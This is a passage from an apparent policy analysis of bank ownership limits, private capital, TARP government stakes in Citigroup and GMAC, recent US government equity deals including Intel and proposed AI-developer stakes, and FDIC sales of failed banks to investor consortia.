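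Comparing private investment before and after 22 September would therefore measure the combined effect of all these events. Investment might have fallen even if the statement prevented a larger fall, or risen because of the government's support for the banks or lower share prices.

### Losses that investors could not value

Private investors may have stayed away mainly because they could not tell how much the banks would lose, and debt overhang makes this problem worse. After its $3 billion loss, the bank in the first example had $87 billion of assets and $80 billion of debts. Suppose investors now think its assets are equally likely to be worth $87 billion or $74 billion.

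| | Shares if assets are worth $87 billion | Shares if assets are worth $74 billion | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new money | $7 billion | $0 | $3.5 billion |
| $3 billion of new money | $10 billion | $0 | $5 billion |

The new $3 billion adds only $1.5 billion to the average value of the shares. The other $1.5 billion goes to creditors and the deposit insurer, whose loss in the bad case falls from $6 billion to $3 billion. To get shares worth the $3 billion it pays, an investor needs 60% of the company. The existing shareholders would then own shares worth $2 billion instead of $3.5 billion, so they would probably refuse the deal.

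Banking law would also prevent this investment, because an investor that wanted to avoid control could not own 60%. If everyone knew that the assets were worth $87 billion, the investor would need only 30% of the company ($3 billion of $10 billion), which is above the old 25% guideline but within the new one-third limit. Doubt about the losses can therefore raise the stake an investor needs above what the policy allows.

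An investor limited to a fraction s of the shares would pay at most the amount K for which its shares are worth what it paid:

K = s(3.5 + K/2), so K = 3.5s / (1 − s/2), in billions of dollars.

The largest sensible investment is $1.0 billion at a 25% limit and $1.4 billion at a one-third limit. The 2008 change raises it by 40% in this example, but $1.4 billion is still less than half of the $3 billion the bank needs.

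The April deals fit this explanation. Investors had demanded large discounts, and Washington Mutual's failure showed that even those had not been large enough. National City's April fundraising had lifted its Tier 1 ratio from 6.65% to 11.40%. American Banker's *Treasury Lends Hand to Nat City-PNC Deal* says the bank still reported a ratio of 11% when it agreed to sell itself. Its chief executive presented the merger as a good match rather than a rescue. But if shareholders had believed the reported capital would cover the coming losses, they would have had little reason to accept PNC's price.

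### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Investors whom the control rules did not deter can help show whether those rules or fear of losses discouraged investment. A mutual fund buying 2% of a bank, for example, had no reason to worry about becoming a bank holding company. If such investors also refused to buy new shares, fear of losses is the better explanation. If a bank could sell many small stakes at a good price but no large ones, the control rules are more likely to be responsible. Mitsubishi was already a bank holding company and invested, but it insisted on a 10% dividend, which suggests it was worried about losses too.

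The size of investors' stakes is a second clue. If many were just below 10%, 25% or one-third, the limits were probably keeping money out. Warburg's stake, including its warrants, was 23.9%, close to its 24.9% limit. TPG's was about 13.5%, or about 16% with all the warrants issued in the deal, so the 25% limit does not seem to have restricted it.

A researcher could also compare bank holding companies with savings institutions, which the statement did not cover. If the statement had an effect, private minority investment after September 2008 should have grown more at bank holding companies than at savings institutions of similar size and with similar loans. This comparison would account for events that affected both groups equally, such as the fall in share prices. It would be misleading if government support favoured one group, or if the savings institutions' regulator relaxed its practice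 at the same time.

Uncertainty about losses was probably the main reason private money was scarce in late 2008, although the control rules still limited how much any one investor would provide. The timing of later investments supports this explanation. American Banker reported that private equity firms and hedge funds bought into weak banks at bargain prices in 2009 and 2010. The statement had been in force since September 2008, so it cannot by itself explain why they waited.

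### New York Community Bancorp in 2024

In March 2024, New York Community Bancorp, a bank holding company with about $114 billion of assets and troubled property loans, raised $1.05 billion from private investors. Liberty Strategic Capital, a private equity firm headed by former Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin, led the group, as Beltran (2024) reported in *The inside story of New York Community Bank’s $1 billion lifeline*.

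The investors paid New York Community Bancorp $2 a share. At that price, the company's existing shares were worth about $1.44 billion, so the new investors together received about 42% of the enlarged company. A single fund supplying the whole amount would have exceeded every limit for a noncontrolling investor, since even one-third of total equity was only about $830 million. According to its prospectus, the company signed separate agreements with each investor. If regulators had treated the investors as a single group, that group could have held more than 25% of the votes.

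Liberty invested $450 million, most of it in shares that carried no votes at first. Liberty Strategic Capital's *Amended Notice to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2024) gives the breakdown:

| Security | Cost | When Liberty could vote the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common stock | $70 million | Immediately |
| Series C preferred stock | $93 million | A small part at once, the rest after a shareholder vote in June |
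| Series B preferred stock | $287 million | After exchange for common stock, which needed regulatory clearance |
| Warrant | Included in the deal | Never in Liberty's hands, because it bought nonvoting stock that converted only on certain transfers |

Liberty filed its amended notice in August, when it held 9.9% of the common stock. It asked to raise that stake to as much as 24.99% and promised to stay below a third of total equity. According to New York Community Bancorp's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2024), Liberty exchanged its last Series B shares for common stock in September, which brought its stake to about 18%. Hudson Bay, another investor in the group, exchanged only enough shares to reach 9.99%.

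Like Warburg, Liberty wanted protection in case shareholders rejected the deal. If they had withheld approval long enough, the company would have owed Liberty cash equal to 60% of its $450 million investment ($270 million), rising to 120% ($540 million) after a year. The shareholders approved the deal in June.

Investors demanded a very low price in this rescue even though there was no general banking crisis or government programme to buy bank shares. At $2 a share, the enlarged company was worth about $2.5 billion, while its accounts showed $8.4 billion of shareholders' equity in June. Bloomberg's *NYCB Raises More Than $1 Billion in Equity* (2024) reported that Mnuchin said he had considered the bank's credit risk before investing. The control rules shaped how the investors divided the shares but did not prevent the investment.

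The nonvoting shares also largely removed the delay. The company received Liberty's $450 million four days after the two sides signed, and Liberty took the last of its voting shares more than six months later. A regulator can therefore review an investor's voting power without delaying its investment, provided the investor is willing to wait for its votes and risk not getting them. However, Mnuchin became the board's lead independent director when the deal closed, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *NYCB Closes Deal With Mnuchin-Led Investors for Capital Infusion*. Liberty had some influence long before the review of its larger stake ended, and by then a regulator would have found it awkward to make the investor leave.

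## Government equity in place of private capital

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks with money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress had created that month. It mostly bought preferred shares without ordinary voting rights, but its ownership peaked at about a third of Citigroup and nearly three-quarters of GMAC, a car lender that had recently become a bank holding company. A private company with stakes of that size would have become a bank holding company too.

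### The Capital Purchase Program

TARP's main scheme for banks, the Capital Purchase Program, made its first purchases on 28 October. They included $25 billion of preferred shares in Citigroup, $25 billion in JPMorgan Chase, $15 billion in Bank of America and $10 billion in Goldman Sachs, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Troubled Asset Relief Program Transactions Report* (2009). In all, the programme invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions, an average of about $290 million each, and recovered $226.8 billion.

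Most banks paid a dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that, as the U.S. Treasury (2009) reported. On Citigroup's $25 billion, that meant $1.25 billion a year at first and $2.25 billion from the sixth year. The increase gave banks good reason to repay within five years. The dividends were cumulative, so a bank that skipped one still owed it. Banks organized as S corporations, whose shareholders pay the tax on the company's profits, paid interest of 7.7% and later 13.8% instead. Those rates are 5% and 9% divided by 0.65, probably because interest is tax-deductible and the top tax rate was 35%.

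The Treasury also received warrants, which let it buy a bank's stock at a set price and so share in any recovery. The banks accepted limits on executive pay and on dividends to their other shareholders.

### Citigroup's conversion to common stock

Citigroup soon needed more capital. On 31 December 2008 the U.S. Treasury bought another $20 billion of its preferred stock under a separate scheme, the Targeted Investment Program, this time with an 8% dividend. That brought the Treasury's total investment in Citigroup to $45 billion.

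By then investors were worried about how much common equity Citigroup had to absorb losses, and preferred stock did not add to it. In July 2009 the Treasury therefore exchanged its original $25 billion of preferred shares for about 7.7 billion common shares at $3.25 each, the same price GIC and Kuwait got. Citigroup received no new cash, but its common equity rose by $25 billion and it no longer owed the Treasury $1.25 billion a year in dividends on the original preferred shares. When it described the plan in March, the U.S. Treasury (2009) acknowledged that the exchange would increase the government's risk. The exchange made the government Citigroup's largest shareholder, with about a third of the company.

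The Treasury sold its common shares during 2010 at an average of $4.14 each and received the proceeds from the last 2.4 billion shares that December. The U.S. Treasury's *Taxpayers Receive $10.5 Billion in Proceeds Today from Final Sale* reports a profit of at least about $12 billion on the whole $45 billion. Nearly $7 billion of that came from the rise in the price of the common shares after the exchange. Abu Dhabi's units had to convert into the same stock at about ten times the price the Treasury paid in the exchange.

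### GMAC, where private owners had to give up control

GMAC was originally the lending arm of General Motors (GM). In 2006 the private equity firm Cerberus bought 51% of it for about $14 billion and GM kept 49%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for GMAC/Ally Financial*. Cerberus could control GMAC without becoming a bank holding company because GMAC's bank in Utah was an industrial loan company, a type of lender that the Bank Holding Company Act does not count as a bank.

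In 2008, that exemption shut GMAC out of much of the government's support for banks. In November, GMAC applied to become a bank holding company, and the Federal Reserve approved the application on 24 December by four votes to one. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Formation of Bank Holding Companies* (2009) explains that neither GM nor Cerberus could comply with the Act's limits on commercial businesses, so neither could keep control of GMAC.

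GM agreed to cut its stake below 10% and hand the remaining shares to an independent trustee, who had three years to sell them. Cerberus distributed most of its shares to its funds' investors and to others who had invested alongside it. The order capped Cerberus at 14.9% of the votes and 33% of total equity, the same limits as in the Federal Reserve's September 2008 statement. In a letter the following March, the Federal Reserve (2009) let Cerberus keep 22.02% of the votes because it would own no nonvoting shares and so would stay under 25% of total equity. Cerberus went from five directors to one and could not do new business with GMAC.

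The government's stake, by contrast, grew. Five days after the Federal Reserve's approval, the Treasury announced a $5 billion investment, which eventually grew to $17.2 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Ally Financial Timeline*. At the end of 2009, it invested another $3.8 billion and raised its stake from 35% to 56%, Retail Banker International reported. Cerberus was the next largest shareholder, with 14.9%. A year later, the Treasury converted another $5.5 billion of preferred stock into common stock, raising its stake to 73.8%.

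GMAC renamed itself Ally Financial in 2010. It planned to sell shares to the public in 2011 but postponed the sale when stock markets fell. Uncertainty about losses at its mortgage subsidiary also delayed the sale. The offering took place in 2014 and cut the government's stake to 15.6%. The Treasury sold its last shares that December.

| Company | Treasury's investment | Largest share of common stock | Final sale | Total received |
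| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citigroup | $45 billion | About a third | December 2010 | About $57 billion |
| GMAC/Ally | $17.2 billion | 73.8% | December 2014 | $19.6 billion |

The Treasury put $17.2 billion into Ally and got back $19.6 billion, of which $14.7 billion came from repayments and share sales and $4.9 billion from dividends and other income. The surplus of $2.4 billion is 14% of the investment, earned over as long as six years. That is a poor return for the risk, since the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether GMAC was solvent when the government stepped in. TARP lost $11.2 billion of the $50.2 billion it put into GM. The profit on Citigroup is therefore weak evidence that taxpayers usually gain from such rescues.

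### The exemption for governments

The Treasury could own 73.8% of a bank holding company because the Bank Holding Company Act covers only "companies". The Act's definition lists corporations, partnerships and trusts but not governments. Alvarez told the Senate that the Federal Reserve read it as excluding the US government and the states as well as foreign governments, which is why a foreign government could have owned Citigroup directly.

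The Act also expressly excludes corporations that the United States or one of its states controls, but not those that foreign governments control. New Jersey's state investment fund could therefore have taken control of Citigroup without becoming a bank holding company, but GIC could not.

One can defend part of this asymmetry by the purpose of the Act's duties. A controlling company has to be able to support its bank, and the US government has more money for that than any fund. Examiners would also learn little from inspecting the Treasury. The separation of banking from commerce is harder to reconcile with what happened at GMAC. From 2009 the government was a large shareholder in both GMAC and GM, and financing GM's cars made up about 80% of GMAC's business, according to the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service explains that officials considered aid to the car lenders important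 for helping the carmakers.

Congress wanted to prevent an owner from using its bank to support its other businesses. The government used GMAC this way openly, as a matter of public policy, a few months after the Federal Reserve required GM and Cerberus to loosen their ties to the company. The Federal Reserve's order also required GMAC to remove contract terms restricting its dealings with other companies, which gave it some protection against becoming a captive lender under any owner.

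### Whether owner vetting caused the bailout

Critics of the ownership rules could argue that taxpayers had to rescue the banks because the law kept private investors out. This is true only if private investors would have supplied most of the $204.9 billion if allowed to take control without becoming bank holding companies.

The amounts make that unlikely. Banks raised $100 billion in the nine months to late April 2008, or roughly $11 billion a month. By 23 January 2009, less than three months after its first purchases, the Treasury had invested $194.2 billion in 317 institutions, or nearly $70 billion a month, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. If scrapping the ownership rules had doubled the earlier private pace, it would have added about $32 billion over the same period, a sixth of what the Treasury supplied. Doubling is a generous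 assumption, because many of the earlier investors had lost money by then.

Pension funds, insurers and investment companies usually hold small stakes, so they had no reason to fear the control rules. Alvarez put the combined assets of such institutions in developed countries at more than $52 trillion, and the whole Capital Purchase Program came to 0.4% of that. Their absence suggests that they feared further losses.

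However, small shareholders may rely on a lead investor to inspect the bank's loans and negotiate the price. Each dollar that TPG put into Washington Mutual came with $2.60 from others, and each dollar that Corsair put into National City came with about $6. If the rules deterred a lead investor, the bank could have missed out on several times what that investor would have put in. My estimate of what the rules cost, a sixth, could therefore be too low.

 

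But both of those deals went ahead under the old policy, and both lead investors lost most of their money within months. After that, other investors had less reason to follow a lead investor.

In early 2009, the ownership rules would have prevented a private investor from rescuing Citigroup, even one willing to take the risk. When the shares fell to $1.55, the roughly 5 billion outstanding were worth about $8 billion. At that price, an investor limited to one-third of the equity could have put in only about $4 billion, while a $25 billion investment would have bought about three-quarters of the company. But the price had fallen that far because investors expected more losses, and nobody was offering to buy control.

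GMAC offers better support for the critics. In March 2009 Cerberus promised not to buy more voting shares, or own any nonvoting ones, without the Federal Reserve's permission. Two months later the Federal Reserve estimated that GMAC would need another $5.6 billion from the government, though GMAC eventually took $3.79 billion, according to F&I and Showroom. The Federal Reserve had thus restricted GMAC's largest private shareholder from adding capital shortly before finding that the company needed more. But GMAC's total need of $17.2 billion was more than Cerberus had paid for its 51% during the boom, and there is no sign that Cerberus wanted to invest more. GMAC had also come under the ownership rules by becoming a bank holding company, which it did partly to get public money.

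One advantage of public money was speed, which looser ownership rules would not have given private investors. The Treasury made its first purchases in the same month that Congress authorized them, while a private investor could face a 60-day review.

The Treasury could also invest in strong and weak banks at the same time. A bank that looks for a rescuer on its own reveals that it is in trouble, but if strong banks take government money too, depositors can't treat taking it as a sign of weakness. Officials presented the programme as a way to help healthy banks lend, and several chief executives said regulators had strongly urged them to join, according to ProPublica's *Capital Purchase Program*. The drawback is that some recipients turned out not to be healthy, so the label was misleading.

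Finally, public money was cheap. If the 10% that Mitsubishi had just obtained from Morgan Stanley was the market rate, a preferred share that pays 5% for five years before the bank redeems it is worth

5 × (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) / 0.1 + 100 × 1.1⁻⁵ = $81 per $100.

On that assumption, the Treasury paid Citigroup $25 billion for shares worth about $20 billion, before counting the warrants. A private investor would have had no reason to do this, but the government did, because it stands behind deposit insurance and a bank failure would have cost it money. In the earlier example of a bank with uncertain losses, the government would get back some of the money that a private investor loses to creditors and the deposit insurer.

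Cheap public capital probably also displaced some private capital, since a bank that can pay the Treasury 5% has little reason to pay someone else 10%. The ownership rules may have made the bailout somewhat larger, but fear of losses and the government's better terms explain much more of its size.

### How the Treasury used its influence

The Treasury mostly stayed out of shareholder votes. Its preferred shares carried no ordinary voting rights, and its policy for common stock was to vote only on core matters, such as electing directors and approving major transactions. It had more influence through the conditions attached to the money.

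Those conditions covered matters that the Federal Reserve did not let private minority investors restrict. Cerberus had to promise not to sign any contract that substantially limited how GMAC paid its executives, whereas TARP imposed pay limits on every bank that took its money. GMAC's filing with securities regulators listed the TARP pay limits and the Treasury's large shareholding among the risks to its business.

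Enforcement was weak at first. GAO criticized the Treasury for not monitoring whether banks followed the limits on pay and dividends or used the money as intended. The Treasury then planned a monthly survey of lending at the 20 largest recipients. A survey cannot force a bank to lend, but a bank that depends on the government's goodwill might lend more than it otherwise would.

Officials also had to decide which banks to admit, which gave applicants a reason to seek political help. Standard terms kept well-connected banks from negotiating a lower dividend than their competitors, but did not prevent favouritism in admissions.

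### The 2025 Intel stake and other completed deals

The US government has since bought shares in companies outside finance when there was no banking crisis. On 22 August 2025, the chipmaker Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, paying a total of $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company.

Of this money, about $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act, a law subsidizing chip production, but had not yet paid. The other $3.2 billion came from an award for making secure chips for the military. Intel was therefore giving up shares for money it had expected to get without giving up any. In exchange, the government dropped its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in profits from it.

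The government has no board seat at Intel and no special right to information. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the shares would be nonvoting, but Intel's announcement describes common stock that the government will vote with the board, with limited exceptions. That agreement makes the stake less passive than the lack of a board seat suggests, because if every share votes, shareholders who oppose the board need about 55.5% of the votes that the government does not hold. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports Intel's warning that the stake reduces other shareholders' voting and governance rights.

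The government also got a five-year warrant for another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant would make it expensive for Intel to sell control of its factories, much like a restrictive covenant. OPB reported that some analysts wondered whether companies would buy more Intel chips to please the president, a kind of influence that doesn't require the government to vote its shares.

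By October 2026 the government had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Some had not yet closed. The Intel stake was worth roughly $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion.

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank, said that Congress explicitly authorized TARP but did not approve the recent purchases. He compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Mint reported that many of the deals use structures whose legal authority is untested.

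### Proposals for public stakes in AI developers

Proposals for the government to own part of OpenAI or other frontier AI developers had not become deals by the summer of 2026. In April, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and give every citizen a share of the returns (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). In June, senior officials were discussing stakes in major AI companies, according to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched the idea to the administration in 2025.

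In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in talks with the US government about a 5% stake in the company. The shares might go into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*. The government had not confirmed the report.

| Company | Status | Government's interest | Money for the company |
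| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | Agreed, August 2025 | 9.9% of common stock, plus a conditional warrant | $8.9 billion, from existing awards |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | Agreed, 2025 | Convertible preferred stock and a warrant | $400 million |
| U.S. Steel | Agreed, 2025 | A "golden share" with a veto over some decisions | None reported |
| OpenAI | Reported talks, July 2026 | 5%, possibly in a public fund | None reported |
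| Leading AI companies | Bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders, June 2026 | 50% of their equity, in a public fund | None reported |

Unlike the bank rescues, the AI proposals would not supply capital. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* puts the value of a 5% stake at nearly $43 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. If the company gives those shares away, its other shareholders lose that amount and it raises nothing. If the government instead bought new shares at the same valuation, a 5% stake would bring in 0.05 × $852 billion / 0.95 = $44.8 billion. Public money could replace private investment in an AI developer only if the government bought new shares.

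Supporters want the public to share in the profits from AI, particularly if it displaces workers. Critics worry that the government would own part of the companies it regulates. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model in June at the administration's request. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money from such a delay, which would give it a reason not to ask for one.

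Altman wanted every major US developer to contribute a 5% stake. Equal stakes would give officials less reason to favour one developer over another, but officials would still have a financial reason to regulate the whole industry leniently. Anthropic suggested a "digital dividend" that the government would fund by taxing AI companies. A tax would not give the government shares or votes, but its revenue would also depend on the companies' success. None of OpenAI's competitors had said whether they would contribute shares. SAN reported that creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress.

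## Investor consortia and shelf charters for failed banks

Roughly 500 US banks failed in the crisis despite the bailout. The FDIC had to find buyers for them, or pay the insured depositors and sell the banks' assets. Other banks were the usual buyers, but many were also short of capital. Private equity firms had money, but only a chartered bank or savings institution can take over deposits from the FDIC.

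The FDIC had always let investors bid if they had conditional approval to open a new bank, though it acknowledged that they might struggle to finish the application in time. Regulators generally close a bank within 90 days of its capital becoming critically low, according to *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis. In November 2008, two agencies changed the process so that investors could get most of their approvals before a failed bank was available to buy.

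### From the pledge to the sealed bid

A group of investors recruits experienced bankers and pledges capital. It then applies to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, for a shelf charter, a preliminary approval for a bank that has no business yet. When it announced the first shelf charter, the OCC (2008) explained that it reviews the managers, the amount and sources of the capital, and a streamlined business plan. The charter then stays inactive for up to 18 months while the group looks for a bank to buy.

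That first charter went to Ford Group Bank, whose investors had about $1.38 billion available. The OCC's *Conditional Approval #901* (2008) shows that Hilltop Holdings, a listed company looking for financial businesses to buy, accounted for $700 million of this, and three private equity funds for the rest. Providing about half of the money would have made Hilltop a bank holding company, and it planned to apply to the Federal Reserve. A shelf charter therefore let investors bid at auction but did not exempt them from the duties that come with controlling a bank.

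The OCC gave its approval before finishing background checks on the managers, who could keep their posts only if they passed. It also kept some control over each deal. Before bidding for its first failed bank, the group had to send the OCC a plan focused on the first 60 days after the purchase, and it could bid only if the agency did not object.

Investors could also use what regulators called an "inflatable charter", buying a small bank that was not failing and expanding it quickly by having it buy failed ones.

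A group that wants to control a bank through a new company needs the Federal Reserve's approval to form a bank holding company. *Shelf Charter Application Requirements* (2008), a guide by the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, told investors to get this approval conditionally before they bid. They also needed conditional approval for deposit insurance. The FDIC (2008) asked for readily available capital, a business plan that complied with the law on lending to local communities, and managers whose finances and backgrounds officials could review. Investors who met these conditions could join the FDIC's list of bidders.

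When a bank is about to fail, the FDIC contacts bidders on the list. Those who sign a confidentiality agreement can inspect loan reviews and other records in an online data room, then submit sealed bids. *Private Equity and Financial Stability* (Johnston-Ross, Ma and Puri, 2021) compares the process to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays what it bid.

Since 1991 the law has required the FDIC to accept the bid that costs its insurance fund least. Suppose a bank owes insured depositors $1 billion, and the FDIC expects to get $700 million for its assets in a liquidation, which would cost the fund $300 million. One bidder will take over all the deposits and assets if the FDIC adds $250 million. Another asks for $200 million plus protection against future losses, and the FDIC expects that protection to cost $70 million. The FDIC accepts the first bid, because the second would cost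 it $270 million. If both bids had cost more than $300 million, it would have liquidated the bank. Bidders do not know the FDIC's estimate of the liquidation cost or the details of its calculation.

### Loss sharing

Under a loss-sharing agreement, the FDIC pays the buyer a fixed percentage of future losses on selected assets of the failed bank. The FDIC began offering these agreements when demand for failed banks fell early in the crisis.

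Loss sharing reduces the uncertainty about losses that had kept investors away from banks that were still open. In the earlier example, investors thought a bank's assets were equally likely to be worth $87 billion or $74 billion, against debts of $80 billion. If the FDIC covered 80% of any fall below $87 billion, the assets would in effect be worth $84.4 billion in the bad case, and the shares would be worth $4.4 billion instead of nothing.

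However, the buyer has less reason to collect loans carefully. If the FDIC bears 95% of a loss, recovering another $100 from a borrower earns the buyer only $5. The FDIC therefore set rules for handling the loans. For example, buyers could claim on the FDIC for struggling homeowners' mortgages only if they offered those homeowners an approved programme of easier repayment terms.

By the end of 2010 the FDIC had signed 222 agreements covering $157 billion of assets. It estimated that it had saved over $39 billion compared with selling the assets for cash, but that figure depends on assumed prices for sales that never took place.

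The private equity purchases of failed banks are hard to interpret because most of them came with loss sharing. Loss-sharing agreements covered 84% of private equity purchases between 2009 and 2014, and 63% of purchases by banks, according to Johnston-Ross, Ma and Puri's *Online Appendix for Private Equity and Financial Stability*. Without this protection, investors might have stayed away even with charters.

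### How a consortium divides a bank

A single fund that buys a whole bank controls it and takes on all the duties of a bank holding company. Several funds can avoid this by owning shares in a new company that buys the bank and becomes the bank holding company. Johnston-Ross and colleagues describe how each fund could stay below 25% of the votes, or below one-third of total equity with less than 15% of the votes, in line with the Federal Reserve's 2008 limits. In such a consortium, no single sponsor controls the new company, so the duties apply only to that company, whereas with a silo fund, control could pass up to the sponsor and its other companies.

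Suppose five funds raise $900 million to buy a failed bank with $9 billion of assets. Four funds would not be enough, because four stakes below 25% of the votes add up to less than 100%. The table shows two ways the five funds could divide the shares.

| | Equal stakes | One larger investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest investor's cheque | $180 million | $288 million |
| Its votes | 20% | 14.9% |
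| Its share of total equity | 20% | 32% |
| Cheque from each of the other four | $180 million | $153 million |
| Votes of each of the other four | 20% | 21.3% |
| Share of total equity of each of the other four | 20% | 17% |

With unequal stakes, the largest investor buys $107 million of voting shares and $181 million of nonvoting ones. Everyone else holds only voting shares.

The arrangement works only if regulators treat the five funds as separate, but the law gives regulators several ways to combine the investors' stakes. Under the Change in Bank Control Act, the Federal Reserve counts as one holding the shares of investors who act in concert, "whether or not pursuant to an express agreement" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). Shares held in concert also count towards the 25% test in the law on savings institutions, as Mondaq (2011) notes. The Bank Holding Company Act defines a company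 broadly, including an "association, or similar organization" (US Code, *Bank Holding Companies*). Five funds that ran a bank jointly could therefore count as one company with 100% of the votes.

The five funds clearly cooperate when they agree on a price and choose managers. Regulators have a harder time judging whether the funds will keep directing the bank together afterwards. If they do, the ban on commerce could apply to the industrial companies they own.

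A fund with large industrial holdings would not sell them to keep a $180 million stake in a bank, so the five funds would have to loosen their ties to one another or sell their bank shares. If all five sold at once for half of what they had paid, each would lose $90 million. If regulators objected before the auction, the funds would lose only the cost of preparing a bid. A consortium therefore has good reason to show regulators its shareholder agreements early, and a natural time to do so is when it applies for a shelf charter.

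### IndyMac becomes OneWest

IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, failed in 2008, and the FDIC ran it for months while looking for a buyer. On 31 December the agency signed a letter of intent to sell it to a new company, IMB HoldCo. Steven Mnuchin, who later led the rescue of New York Community Bancorp, headed the investors. The FDIC's *Fact Sheet* lists the others:

- J.C. Flowers, a private equity firm that specializes in finance;
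- Paulson & Co., a hedge fund manager;
- MSD Capital, which invests for Michael Dell and his family;
- Stone Point Capital, a private equity firm;
- a fund managed by George Soros's firm;
- an affiliate of Silar Advisors, an investment firm.

The fact sheet does not give their individual stakes. It puts the price at about $13.9 billion, but the investors provided only a small part of this in cash. They planned to put in $1.3 billion of capital, and the FDIC agreed to keep lending to the bank against its assets. HousingWire's *IndyMac Deal Closes, Financial Freedom Becomes Part of OneWest Bank* reported that the investors put in $1.55 billion when the sale closed in March 2009. FDIC (2009) reported that the new bank, OneWest, took all the deposits and bought about $20.7 billion of assets at a discount of $4.7 billion. The investors' equity was therefore roughly a tenth of the approximately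 $16 billion that OneWest paid for the assets.

The discount gave OneWest a cushion against losses, so the FDIC's protection started late. OneWest bore the first 20% of losses on the covered home loans. The FDIC would then pay 80% of the next 10% and 95% of anything beyond that. These percentages presumably refer to the size of the loan portfolio, since nobody knew the total losses in advance. On that reading, if a $10 billion portfolio lost $4 billion, OneWest would bear

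$2 billion + 0.2 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $1 billion = $2.25 billion,

and the FDIC would pay the other $1.75 billion. The FDIC also kept most of the cash flow from about $2 billion of construction and other loans. It expected the failure to cost its fund $10.7 billion altogether.

IndyMac was a savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings institutions, vetted the investors instead of the Federal Reserve. Mortgage Daily reported that the office gave preliminary clearance after considering the group's character, integrity, finances, managers and business plan.

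Later in 2009, the investors also used OneWest to take over the deposits of another failed Californian savings bank, according to the FDIC's *OneWest Bank, FSB, Pasadena, California, Assumes All of the Deposits* (2009). CIT, a commercial lender, bought OneWest's parent company in 2015 for about $3.4 billion.

### BankUnited and the higher bid that lost

BankUnited was a Florida savings bank with $12.8 billion of assets. Over 60% of its loans were mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. It looked for an investor but found none, and the Office of Thrift Supervision closed it on 21 May 2009.

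By then the FDIC had run an auction. It contacted 62 potential bidders, and 30 of them examined the bank, according to the FDIC's *BankUnited IPO Supplemental Fact Sheet* (2011). Only three submitted bids, five in total, and none followed the FDIC's standard terms. The bidders were J.C. Flowers, the Canadian bank Toronto Dominion, and a group led by John Kanas, who had run North Fork Bank in New York.

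Kanas's group won although Flowers had offered more. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) compared the bids after the FDIC released them and found that Flowers had valued the assets $205 million higher and would have paid up to $86 million more for the deposits. But Flowers apparently wanted to be able to transfer assets covered by loss sharing without the FDIC's consent. The law firm inferred this from a note FDIC staff had made on the bid form and from people who knew the process.

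The FDIC had a plausible reason to turn down the extra $291 million. It was going to share losses on $10.7 billion of assets, and those losses would depend partly on how well the owner managed the assets. If the FDIC was paying 95% of the losses, an extra $306 million of losses under a less capable owner, or about 3% of the covered assets, would have cancelled out Flowers's higher offer. The FDIC therefore had an interest in who owned the bank long after the auction, and the least-cost test worked partly as a way of vetting owners.

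Banker & Tradesman's *The Bidding War for Failed Banks* reported that later in 2009 the FDIC began publishing only the winning bids. The agency planned to publish losing bids again, but without showing which bidder had made which bid. That made it harder for outsiders to check similar decisions.

The winners put $900 million into a new savings bank, also called BankUnited. The FDIC's *BankUnited Acquires the Banking Operations of BankUnited, FSB, Coral Gables, Florida* (2009) lists four investment firms (WL Ross, Carlyle, Blackstone and Centerbridge) and four smaller investors, including the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. No private equity owner had more than 24.99%, according to Retail Banker International's *The 34th US bank to fail this year*. If everyone paid the same price per share, none of them put in more than about $225 million.

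The FDIC was to pay 80% of the first $4 billion of losses on the covered assets and 95% of the rest, according to the blog Mock the Market (2009), which called the guarantee "ridiculously sweet". Ignoring any profits, losses on the covered assets would have had to reach $6 billion before the bank's share used up the $900 million (0.2 × $4 billion + 0.05 × $2 billion). Without loss sharing, losses of $900 million would have used it up.

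| | IndyMac (OneWest) | BankUnited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets bought | $20.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Investors' new equity | $1.55 billion | $900 million |
| FDIC's share of covered losses | None of the first 20%, then 80%, then 95% | 80% of the first $4 billion, then 95% |
| FDIC's estimate of its cost | $10.7 billion | $4.9 billion, later $5.7 billion |
| Exit | Sale to CIT in 2015 | Stock market listing in January 2011 |

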